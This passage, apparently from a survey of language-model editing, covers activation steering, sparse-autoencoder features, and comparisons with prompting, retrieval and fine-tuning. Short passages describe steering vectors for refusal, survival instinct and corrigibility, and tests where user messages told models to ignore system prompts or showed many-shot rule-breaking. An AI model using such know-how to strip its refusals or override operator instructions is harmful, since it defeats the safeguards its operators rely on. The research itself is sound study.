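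The settings used for GPT-J do not simply carry over to newer models. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT on LLaMA with layers 5 to 10 and a λ of 4,000. The Mamba study applied ROME to a non-transformer model. *Moir* (2026) reports applying up to 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit to OLMo2, Llama3 and Qwen3. Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores fell to near zero with the usual covariance matrix from Wikipedia text, but stayed close to their original level with a different matrix. The other two models stayed stable with either matrix. As in the two-neuron example, the protection depends on the sample used to compute the matrix, and *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) notes that 100,000 Wikipedia samples cannot cover everything a model knows.

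### What the editor has to supply

Both methods take a fact as a subject, a relation and a new object. One CounterFact record changes the position of the American football player Percy Snow. The subject is "Percy Snow", the relation is a prompt with a gap for the name ("[name], the"), and the new object is "goaltender" instead of "linebacker". The editor has to mark the subject because the key comes from its last token. MEMIT takes a list of such requests, and no two may assign different objects to the same subject and relation.

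An edit works in only one direction. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook. That requires a second edit with "Apple" as the subject. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues add that the edit format does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematics, linguistic knowledge or knowledge of how to do things.

A gender stereotype fits this form badly. Entering "nurse" as the subject and "he" as the new object would make "he" the likely pronoun, when the aim is to make "he" and "she" equally likely. The value search could use that objective instead, since gradient descent can minimise |log p(he) − log p(she)| as easily as it can raise the probability of "Rome". But the key would still belong to one word, so each profession would need its own edit, and a sentence that suggests a woman without naming a profession would have no key to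 edit.

Style and toxicity fit even less well. A formal tone affects nearly every word of a reply, whatever the subject, so there is no single object to replace. When a model continues an angry forum comment with a slur, the slur may depend on the whole comment, which may contain no name whose last token could serve as the key.

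## Activation steering in dense transformers

A formal tone gives ROME no key to edit, but activation steering doesn't need one. It relies on the hypothesis that a trained model represents many properties of text, such as sentiment or politeness, as directions in the space of its internal vectors. If so, moving a vector along the right direction should give the output more of that property, whatever the text is about:

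h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the output in the opposite direction.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe several advantages of steering over fine-tuning and prompting. Finding v takes only ordinary runs of the model, with no training. An operator can adjust α continuously, which isn't possible with the words in a prompt. The vector uses none of the model's context window. An operator can switch the steering off at any time, or steer two conversations differently with the same copy of the model. They also suspect that steering can produce combinations that no prompt would, such as eloquent mathematical prose from a model whose training text had none. They doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill,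 and it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide.

### Four ways to find a direction

Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, builds a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the vectors that enter a chosen layer. They subtract the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors to get the steering vector. They then multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the vectors of a new prompt at the same layer, starting from the first token. With this vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

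"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and a single pair cannot separate the sentiment from the rest. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs so that accidental differences cancel. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The vector is the average difference at the letter's token:

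v = (1/N) × sum over N questions of (a⁺ − a⁻)

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the residual-stream vectors for the two versions. Balancing which letter stands for the behaviour keeps v from simply encoding "A" against "B".

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers and that the behaviour is refusing requests:

| Question | Refusing answer | Complying answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
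| 2 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

The average difference is (2, 0). The second number falls in one pair and rises in another, so its changes cancel out. Adding the average difference to the vector (1, 2) with a strength of 1.5 gives (4, 2), and with a strength of −0.5 it gives (0, 2).

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, to get truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on each head of the 7B LLaMA model to tell true answers from false ones. For many heads the probe did no better than chance, but the best one was right 83.3% of the time. They then changed only the heads with the most accurate probes:

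new head output = head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ. They chose 48 heads and an α of 15, so each head's output shifts by 15 standard deviations along θ.

θ can be the probe's weights or the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. On a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness, the model got 42.3% with the direction between averages, 34.8% with the probe's weights, 31.2% with a random direction and 30.5% unsteered. The direction that best separates two kinds of text is therefore not always the one that best changes the output. Because the shift is the same at every token, Li and colleagues could also write it into the model's bias terms, which turns steering into a weight edit.

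The fourth source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the vectors of one layer of a finished model. It rebuilds each vector h from a few directions on a long list:

z = f(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and f sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and researchers name each feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it. To steer the model, they add that column to h, or set the feature's entry in z to a fixed value and reconstruct h from z. The set of features resembles a codebook, but the autoencoder does not change the original model. An editor needs no examples of the behaviour if the autoencoder has learned a matching feature.

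### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer of two Llama 2 Chat models. Layer 13 worked best in the 7B model, which has 32 layers, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13B model. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked in other layers, and worked better in some earlier ones, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information. Turner and colleagues found that a "weddings" vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, where it raised the share of texts mentioning weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

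Activation addition changes the activations at the first tokens of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition changes them at every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that intervening at so many tokens limits how strongly they can steer before the text deteriorates, and that intervening at fewer would help.

The same α can be a nudge in one layer and a shove in another, because the length of the residual-stream vectors varies with depth and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports strength as a fraction of the usual length:

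η = |α| × m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer. If m is 10 and r is 50, an α of 2 gives an η of 0.4.

In early experiments on the 13B model, steering raised the average probability of the answer that showed a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63 at a multiplier of 1 and lowered it to 0.28 at −1. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at 1 and fell to 0.45 at −1. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at 1 and to 0.56 at −1. These averages come from only 50 questions for each behaviour, and the researchers also used the held-out questions to find the best layers. Li and colleagues doubled the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

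### How much the effect varies

A steering vector that works on average can still move some inputs the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition to 40 data sets, mostly about personality and behaviour, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against strength. If the difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

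Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and in several data sets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Some behaviours seemed impossible to steer at all. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Models were easier to steer towards "A" than "B" in some data sets and towards "B" in others, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. Questions were usually easier to steer when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No".

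They also tested the vectors under new instructions, such as a prompt asking the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually still worked, though less well on average. The vectors worked best where the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a problem for editors, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

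Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours to find features of the training data that predict unreliable steering. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way as the final vector. In the refusal example above, the cosine similarities are about 0.89, 1 and 0.71. If the three differences had been (6, 0), (−2, 3) and (2, −3), their average would still give the steering vector (2, 0), but the similarities would be about 1, −0.55 and 0.55, so one difference would point away from the vector. Steering also worked better when the vectors for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave clearly different vectors that performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with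 the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple for the way the model represents a behaviour.

### Concepts that seemed impossible to steer

Another explanation for such failures is that a usable direction exists but researchers looked for it in the wrong place. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (February 2026), Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan tested this explanation in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 512 concepts, covering fears, love of particular places, personas, academic experts and moods.

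To find a vector, they asked the model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to adopt the concept, for example to play someone afraid of marriage, and an algorithm looked for the direction that separated the two halves. They had to choose which token's vectors to give the algorithm. The model's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The table gives the percentage of concepts they steered successfully with each of these tokens, and with a rule that chose one of the four separately for each layer.

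| Token | Fears | Love of places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

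The earlier study that supplied the concepts used the closing marker. With that token, steering failed for nine in ten fears, while the marker two tokens earlier worked for three quarters of fears. Choosing one of four tokens in each of 32 layers gives 4³² combinations, too many to try, so the rule picks the token in each layer that pays the most attention to the added instruction. It clearly beat the best single token only for the experts. For the other classes it did about as well as that token, and the editor did not have to know in advance which token was best.

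Their second change was to the training labels, which are usually 1 for every prompt with the instruction and 0 for every other prompt. But an instruction to be afraid of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?". Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%. Their full method, which also selects layers, steered about 95% of the concepts.

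Choosing which layers to steer seems to have helped least in this model, since steering all of them worked best. The choice matters more when an editor changes only a few layers. In a test with 25 concepts, steering worked better in layers where tokens paid significant attention to the instruction than in other layers. These high-attention layers were mostly in the middle of the 8B model, but towards the front of a 70B Llama model and the back of two Qwen models. The rule of thumb that middle layers work best came from smaller models and may not hold for larger ones.

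These results weaken earlier negative findings. When one recipe fails to produce a working vector, that is poor evidence that the model has no direction for the concept. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all 40 data sets and took their vectors at the answer letter, so some of their unsteerable behaviours might respond to a better recipe. They also listed small or poor data sets among the possible causes. But Davarmanesh and colleagues did not retest those behaviours. Their success rate counts concepts, so it does not show how often a vector that generally steers a concept fails on individual inputs. Braun found that a behaviour remains hard to steer when the wording changes, but a different token position might still work, because position can matter much more than wording.

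### What stronger steering costs

Steering can produce the intended behaviour but make the text less natural. When Turner and colleagues steered the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to continue negative film reviews positively, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 56.4%, but its disfluency score, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 9.4 to 21.0. When they steered it from positive to negative, success rose from 17.5% to 43.2% and disfluency from 9.0 to 24.2. Their main evidence that steering leaves general knowledge intact is a test of GPT-2 XL on factual questions, in which a single vector, for the harmless topic of weddings, hardly changed the answers.

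Li and colleagues found a different problem. As they raised the steering strength, the model answered more questions with "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but is uninformative. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness therefore rose at first and then fell. At the strength they chose, steering raised the prediction loss of Vicuna, another LLaMA-based chatbot, on ordinary web text from 2.63 to 3.36.

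Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because GPT-4 and human readers both rated the text as worse when the multipliers were larger. To test general ability, they took 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and measured the probability the model gave to the right answer out of two. The unsteered model gave it 0.63 and the steered versions gave it between 0.57 and 0.65, which the researchers consider no significant change. But random guessing would give 0.5, so the drop to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

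More recent comparisons find that how much steering reduces general ability depends on the method. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that contrastive activation addition often barely reduces general ability in Llama models, while methods that use the main axes of variation in the activations cause larger and more consistent losses. Steering was also sensitive to prompt format. Encoding the same request in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, weakened steering more consistently than any other change.

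The broadest of these tests, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. It measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, as well as the intended concept. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-made prompt without also doing more damage overall, which agrees with the ranking that Wu and colleagues had reported for Gemma models. Methods that learned their direction by training generally offered a better trade-off than those that computed one without training. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still produced the concept, but the answers became less fluent and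 less relevant to the question. All the single-layer methods used layer 20 in both models, so the choice of layer could account for some of the weaker results.

An editor who searches many layers and strengths will also find some settings that look safe by luck. To guard against this, Raj chooses the settings on one set of questions and tests them on another. The test covers seven behaviours in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj first picks the layer with the largest effect, then the multiplier from −2 to 2 that changes the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a fixed number of percentage points. The setting passes if, without further adjustment, it still changes the behaviour on new questions and the loss of accuracy stays within the limit.

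When the limit on accuracy loss was one point, 37.5% of the settings passed. This rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five. The changes in behaviour carried over well to the new questions, which suggests that the accuracy tests caused most of the failures. The 37.5% is partly a result of strict testing, because Raj counts a loss at the pessimistic end of its margin of error, and with about 1,500 questions per benchmark that margin alone can use up much of a one-point limit. But some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, which Raj checked with school mathematics problems and a text-prediction test. Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions also carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

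### Autoencoder features that do not steer

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of directions for steering, but a feature that recognises a concept may do little to produce it. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured the interpretability and steerability of 65,536 features from an autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. For interpretability, they scored how well each feature matched a concept from a fixed list. For steerability, they gave a vision-language model called LLaVA a blank white image, fixed one feature at a high value, and asked for one word describing the picture. Words closer to the feature's concept scored higher.

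| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Interpretability and steerability are nearly unrelated in the table. About 39% of the features scored high on interpretability, meaning above the average for all the features, and 44% scored high on steerability. Chance alone would put about 17% in both groups, and 18.84% were in both. An editor who picks a feature for its clear label therefore learns very little about whether it will steer. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with their concept bottleneck model before they added adversarial training. Because the cutoff is the average, the table doesn't show how many features would be good enough for a given purpose.

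Many concepts also had no feature. The autoencoder covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore removed the features with the lowest scores and trained a small concept bottleneck beside the rest, with one unit for each concept a user requests. This raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average.

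Kulkarni and colleagues tested the combined design on two LLaVA-type models and on UnCLIP, which generates images. They didn't steer a text-only language model, and the autoencoder read vectors from an image encoder, so the percentages can't be carried over to a language model's features. They do, however, cite earlier work on language models in which interpretable features also failed to steer.

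## The case for prompts, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning

An autoencoder may have no feature that makes a chatbot talk about baseball, but anyone can ask the chatbot to do so. Developers train chatbots to follow written instructions, so a prompt uses an ability the model already has. Developers can also put new facts in the prompt, or use further training to write them into the weights when there are too many for the prompt. People who favour these methods accept that internal edits can work, but argue that an edit is worth the trouble only if it works better than the ordinary methods, and that it often doesn't.

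### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because no existing benchmark compared steering methods directly. They tested two layers in each of two models, the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they used 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", taken from automatically generated labels of autoencoder features.

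For each concept, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test set. The researchers try several steering strengths on five of the instructions and score the best one on the other five. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers, and the three grades combine as a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The prompting baseline takes little effort. GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept in every response, and that instruction is placed before the request.

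| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Internal vectors of the prompt's tokens, by a trained low-rank change | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Some weight matrices, by a trained low-rank change | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Internal vectors, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
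| DiffMean | Internal vectors, along the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal vectors, along one feature's direction | 0.165 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of a matrix with few columns and a matrix with few rows. ROME's rank-one change has the same form, but ROME calculates it from a formula instead of learning it from examples.

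In *AxBench*, prompting clearly beat LoReFT only on the larger model. On the 2B model, the two scored about the same (0.698 against 0.701 and 0.731 against 0.722 in the two settings). On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07 in both settings, against 0.777 and 0.764 for LoReFT, but even that is little more than half of the possible 2 points. *AxBench* tests only English, a gap that *CLaS-Bench* (2026) was designed to fill.

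### Better features and better-trained vectors

Autoencoders score poorly partly because of which features the benchmark uses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that most features either recognise a concept or produce it, and few do both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoder's score on the 9B model. With this selection, the autoencoder beat every other method that changes internal vectors at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best such method's score at layer 20. But even tripling the original layer 20 score of 0.191 would give only about 0.57, roughly half of what prompting achieved.

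Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that fire mostly on posts with a particular tag, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting also improved, perhaps because the tags were simpler than the old labels, and stayed ahead. The gap between steering and prompting in the concept grade mostly closed, so the remaining difference must come largely from steered answers being less fluent or less responsive to the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also selected features that already matched some tag well, which doesn't help an editor whose concept has no such feature.

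They also doubt the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes gave a concept grade of zero to text that plainly matched the topic. In a small trial, Danish students graded some answers more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that its grading favours particular methods.

Training the steering vector better has narrowed the gap further. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, start from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, trains one vector for two opposite jobs. When the system adds the vector, the answer with the concept should become the more probable of the two. When the system removes the vector's direction, the ordinary answer should. The removal step is

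h′ = h − (ReLU(h·w) / |w|²) × w

where w is the vector. If h points along w, this subtracts exactly that component, and if h points the other way it changes nothing. During training they also vary the steering strength at random, so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

| Model and layer | Prompting | DiffMean | Vector trained with RePS | LoRA trained with RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
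| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | not tested | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | not tested | 1.269 | 0.982 |

The trained vector reaches about 83% of the prompting score on the 9B model at layer 20, and a similar share on the two larger models. On the 2B model, it beats prompting at layer 10 but not at layer 20, while the trained LoRA beats prompting at both. The new objective accounts for only part of the improvement. A vector trained with the older objective, but with the same varied strengths and careful search for settings, scored 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 1.228 on the 27B model. The Gemma 3 scores come from only 100 concepts and much longer answers, so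 they alone don't show that steering improves with model size.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the internal vectors that a steering vector does not. They ran the same answers with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the vectors strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Panickssery and colleagues had suspected that this uniform push limits steering. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the token:

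h′ = h + α × ReLU(h·w + b) × v

Here v is the steering direction, and w and b are trained to determine where to apply it. If h·w + b is −2 at one token and 3 at the next, h stays the same at the first token and changes by 3αv at the second. The formula is trained to reproduce the effect of prompts, and the training can leave out cases where the prompt failed. On two of AxBench's concept sets, the trained formula scored above both prompting and LoRA, although on the set for the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

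These methods are more like ordinary fine-tuning than their names suggest, since they all learn from example answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a LoRA with a "shift adapter" on the 2B model and 500 AxBench concepts. The LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867. That test used shorter answers and different instructions from the original, so its scores can't be compared with the ones above. The small gap between the two suggests that a fairly simple change to the model can do much of what LoRA does for steering.

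### Keeping new facts outside the weights

For facts, the simplest alternative to editing the model is to put the new fact in the prompt. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes an in-context editor that turns each edit into a sentence, puts the sentences before the question, and relies on the model's attention to apply them. This method can handle only as many edits as fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

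A retrieval system removes that limit by storing the edits elsewhere and adding only the relevant ones. A typical system turns the question and every stored edit into vectors and picks the edits closest to the question. The version in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* picks four, because the hardest questions in one of its test sets depend on four edits. Suppose one stored edit changes the capital of Kenya to Mombasa. A question about the Kenyan seat of government should retrieve that edit, and the model can answer from it. A question about the Kenyan city on Lake Victoria will probably retrieve it too, and the model then has to ignore it. A system that always returns the four closest edits will do so even when none of them is relevant to the question.

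Some systems therefore include a check. MeLLo, as *COMPKE* (2025) describes it, splits a question into steps, retrieves an edit for each, and has the model judge whether the edit matters. Its successor PokeMQA retrieves in two stages to find the right edits more often. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes WISE, which keeps the original weights and puts all the edits into a second set, called a side memory. A router chooses between them for each prompt. GRACE stores edits as pairs of keys and values in a codebook beside the model, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks replace the model's own activations.

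The strongest general claim for leaving the weights alone comes from He and colleagues, who compared their retrieval approach with ten editors. These included the locate-and-edit methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, as well as WISE and a fine-tuning method, AdaLoRA, which is a variant of LoRA. However, fine-tuning results can vary enormously depending on how researchers run it.

### Fine-tuning in its usual order

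Yang and colleagues argue for ordinary fine-tuning that trains repeatedly on the whole set of facts, rather than on one fact at a time. They compared the two approaches by teaching 1,000 zsRE facts to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With AdaLoRA, the model answered 3.8% of the edited questions correctly after training on one fact at a time, and 90.5% after repeated passes over the whole set. With FT-M, another fine-tuning method, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 99.7%.

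Dividing the facts into five groups showed where the old order went wrong. After FT-M finished the last group, its success rate was 96% on that group but had fallen to 51% on the first. With repeated passes, all five groups ended between 97% and 99%.

Another baseline, FT-L, scored 0% in both orders. It follows the restricted fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues had used and trains only on the last token of the answer. This method can hardly teach a model to produce a whole name unaided, so comparisons that relied on it provided little evidence about fine-tuning.

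Repeated passes still hurt general ability when the weights were updated after each fact. Updating after a batch of facts lessened the damage but slightly reduced generalisation. Yang and colleagues combined both changes with a well-chosen layer or matrix, called the result LocFT-BF, and compared it with six editors on 3,000 facts. The table shows some of the results for the Llama model. General ability is average accuracy on five benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation.

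| Editor | zsRE, edited questions | zsRE, paraphrases | zsRE, general ability | CounterFact, edited prompts | CounterFact, generalisation | CounterFact, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 57.3 | n/a | n/a | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
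| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

Across three models and three data sets, LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations and the best generalisation in six. The specialised editors' results varied far more between models than LocFT-BF's did. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama answered 64.5% of the edited zsRE questions correctly, but Mistral answered only 3.3% and Qwen 2.7%. LocFT-BF took less than a second per fact, compared with about ten seconds for MEMIT. After LocFT-BF put 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the paraphrases correctly, while its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

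LocFT-BF's main weakness is generalisation on CounterFact, where it scored 11.8% in Qwen, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. The test puts unrelated text before the prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit are suited to this because they use random openings when making the edit. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning outperforms both when its training also includes random openings.

The comparison has two other limits. Fine-tuning revisits every fact in each pass, which helps it in a test meant to represent facts arriving over time. Yang and colleagues answer that training takes little compute, so an operator can retrain on all the facts collected so far. The more serious limit is that they replaced the usual locality test with tests of general ability, which they consider a more rigorous check for damage. But a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can keep its mathematics and translation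 skills and still wrongly place the Louvre there too. Unrestricted fine-tuning failed in this way in Meng and colleagues' tests. LocFT-BF may well do better, but the benchmark scores cannot establish that it does.

### Objections from those who edit

A prompt takes up context in every conversation, and users can try to talk the model out of following it. Users can't change steering, weight edits or built-in edit points unless they have access to the model's internals. Researchers have tested this advantage directly, at least for steering.

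Wu, Yu and colleagues used vectors trained with RePS to keep a concept out of a model's answers, and compared them with a system prompt telling the model to avoid it. They scored answers as in AxBench but reversed the concept grade, so that 2 meant the concept was absent. In the ordinary version of the test, the prompt scored higher than the vectors at every model size, for example 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model.

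They then took 20 simple rules and wrote user messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, the prompt scored 0.275, or 0.135 when the instructions came after the user's message, while the vector scored 0.734. Prompts were less resistant to these attacks in larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector's advantage depended on the layer. In the 9B model, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's 0.561.

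Another attack fills the context with examples of the model breaking its rules. On the 12B model, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after them. However, placing the prompt after the examples made the model prone to revealing its instructions. These tests didn't include factual edits or models designed to be edited, so the case for using Steerling's units or a ROME edit to defend against hostile users still rests only on analogy.

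There is less evidence on whether retrieval can detect when an edit applies. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, WISE answered between 4% and 38% of edited questions correctly, depending on the model and data set. But a wrong answer could come from the router sending the question to the old weights or from a poorly trained side memory, and the scores don't distinguish these causes. Yang and colleagues included no system that retrieves edits into the prompt, so their comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning beats such a system.

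The main complaint about fine-tuning from researchers who work on model editing is that it changes more than the intended fact. Limiting how far the weights can move reduces these side effects but tends to tie the new fact to the wording of its training sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this trade-off in LLaDA, the diffusion model that outscored Steerling. When side effects were about equal, targeted edits carried over to paraphrases much better than restricted fine-tuning did. Editing 500 facts lowered the average score on six general tasks only from 76.3 to 76.2.

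Fine-tuning can also weaken earlier edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated data, which weakened the edits in all but a few cases. An operator who corrects facts with MEMIT and later fine-tunes the model for customer service may lose some of the corrections. A fair comparison of the methods needs to allow each the same amount of damage to the model and include texts close to the edited fact, as Hewitt, Chen and colleagues did with LoRA, MEMIT and Backpack sense vectors.

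## Backpack, LoRA and MEMIT at equal damage

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, by Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, comes closer than any other work to a direct comparison between a model designed to be edited and methods for editing ordinary transformers. Each method gets one simple training example per behaviour and is tested only on harder, more natural text. The edited model may become only very slightly worse at predicting general text.

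They express that last limit as a ratio. An edited model qualifies if

(its loss on general text) / (the original model's loss) ≤ 1 + ε

where ε is 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001, so the loss may rise by 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The original Backpack's perplexity of about 20 corresponds to a loss of 3.0. Under the loosest cap that loss may reach 3.003, and under the strictest 3.00003. Even the loosest cap is demanding. The edit that tied one random token to another, with its rise of about a quarter of one percent, would have failed it.

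Hewitt, Chen and colleagues train for at most ten passes over the examples and keep the last version of the model that is still within the damage cap, so a method that damages the model quickly has to stop early. They consider the stricter caps more important because the aim is to change the model as little as possible.

### Six data sets

They built three data sets and adapted three existing ones.

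| Data set | Training example | What counts as success on the test texts | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | At least 20% probability on the capital | Another city in the same country, such as Kyoto for Japan |
| Chief executives | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | At least 5% on the name | Chief executives of companies outside the training set |
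| Stereotypes, from StereoSet | "coldhearted" as an attribute of researchers, to be made less likely | Less than 0.1% on the stereotyped word | Dictionary definitions of the same groups |
| Gender | "The nurse said", then "he" or "she" | The two pronouns within a factor of 1.5 of each other | Texts that already give the person's pronoun, which the model should repeat |
| Recent subjects | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | At least 5% on a name from the opening of her Wikipedia article | Subjects whose facts stopped changing before 2019, such as the Galileo space probe |
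| Rare verbs | "The pilots screen incoming flight data", not "screens" | The correct form at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one | Ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs |

The pass marks are low because natural text can reasonably continue in many ways. After "the capital of Mauritius is", a good model may give much of its probability to "the" or "near".

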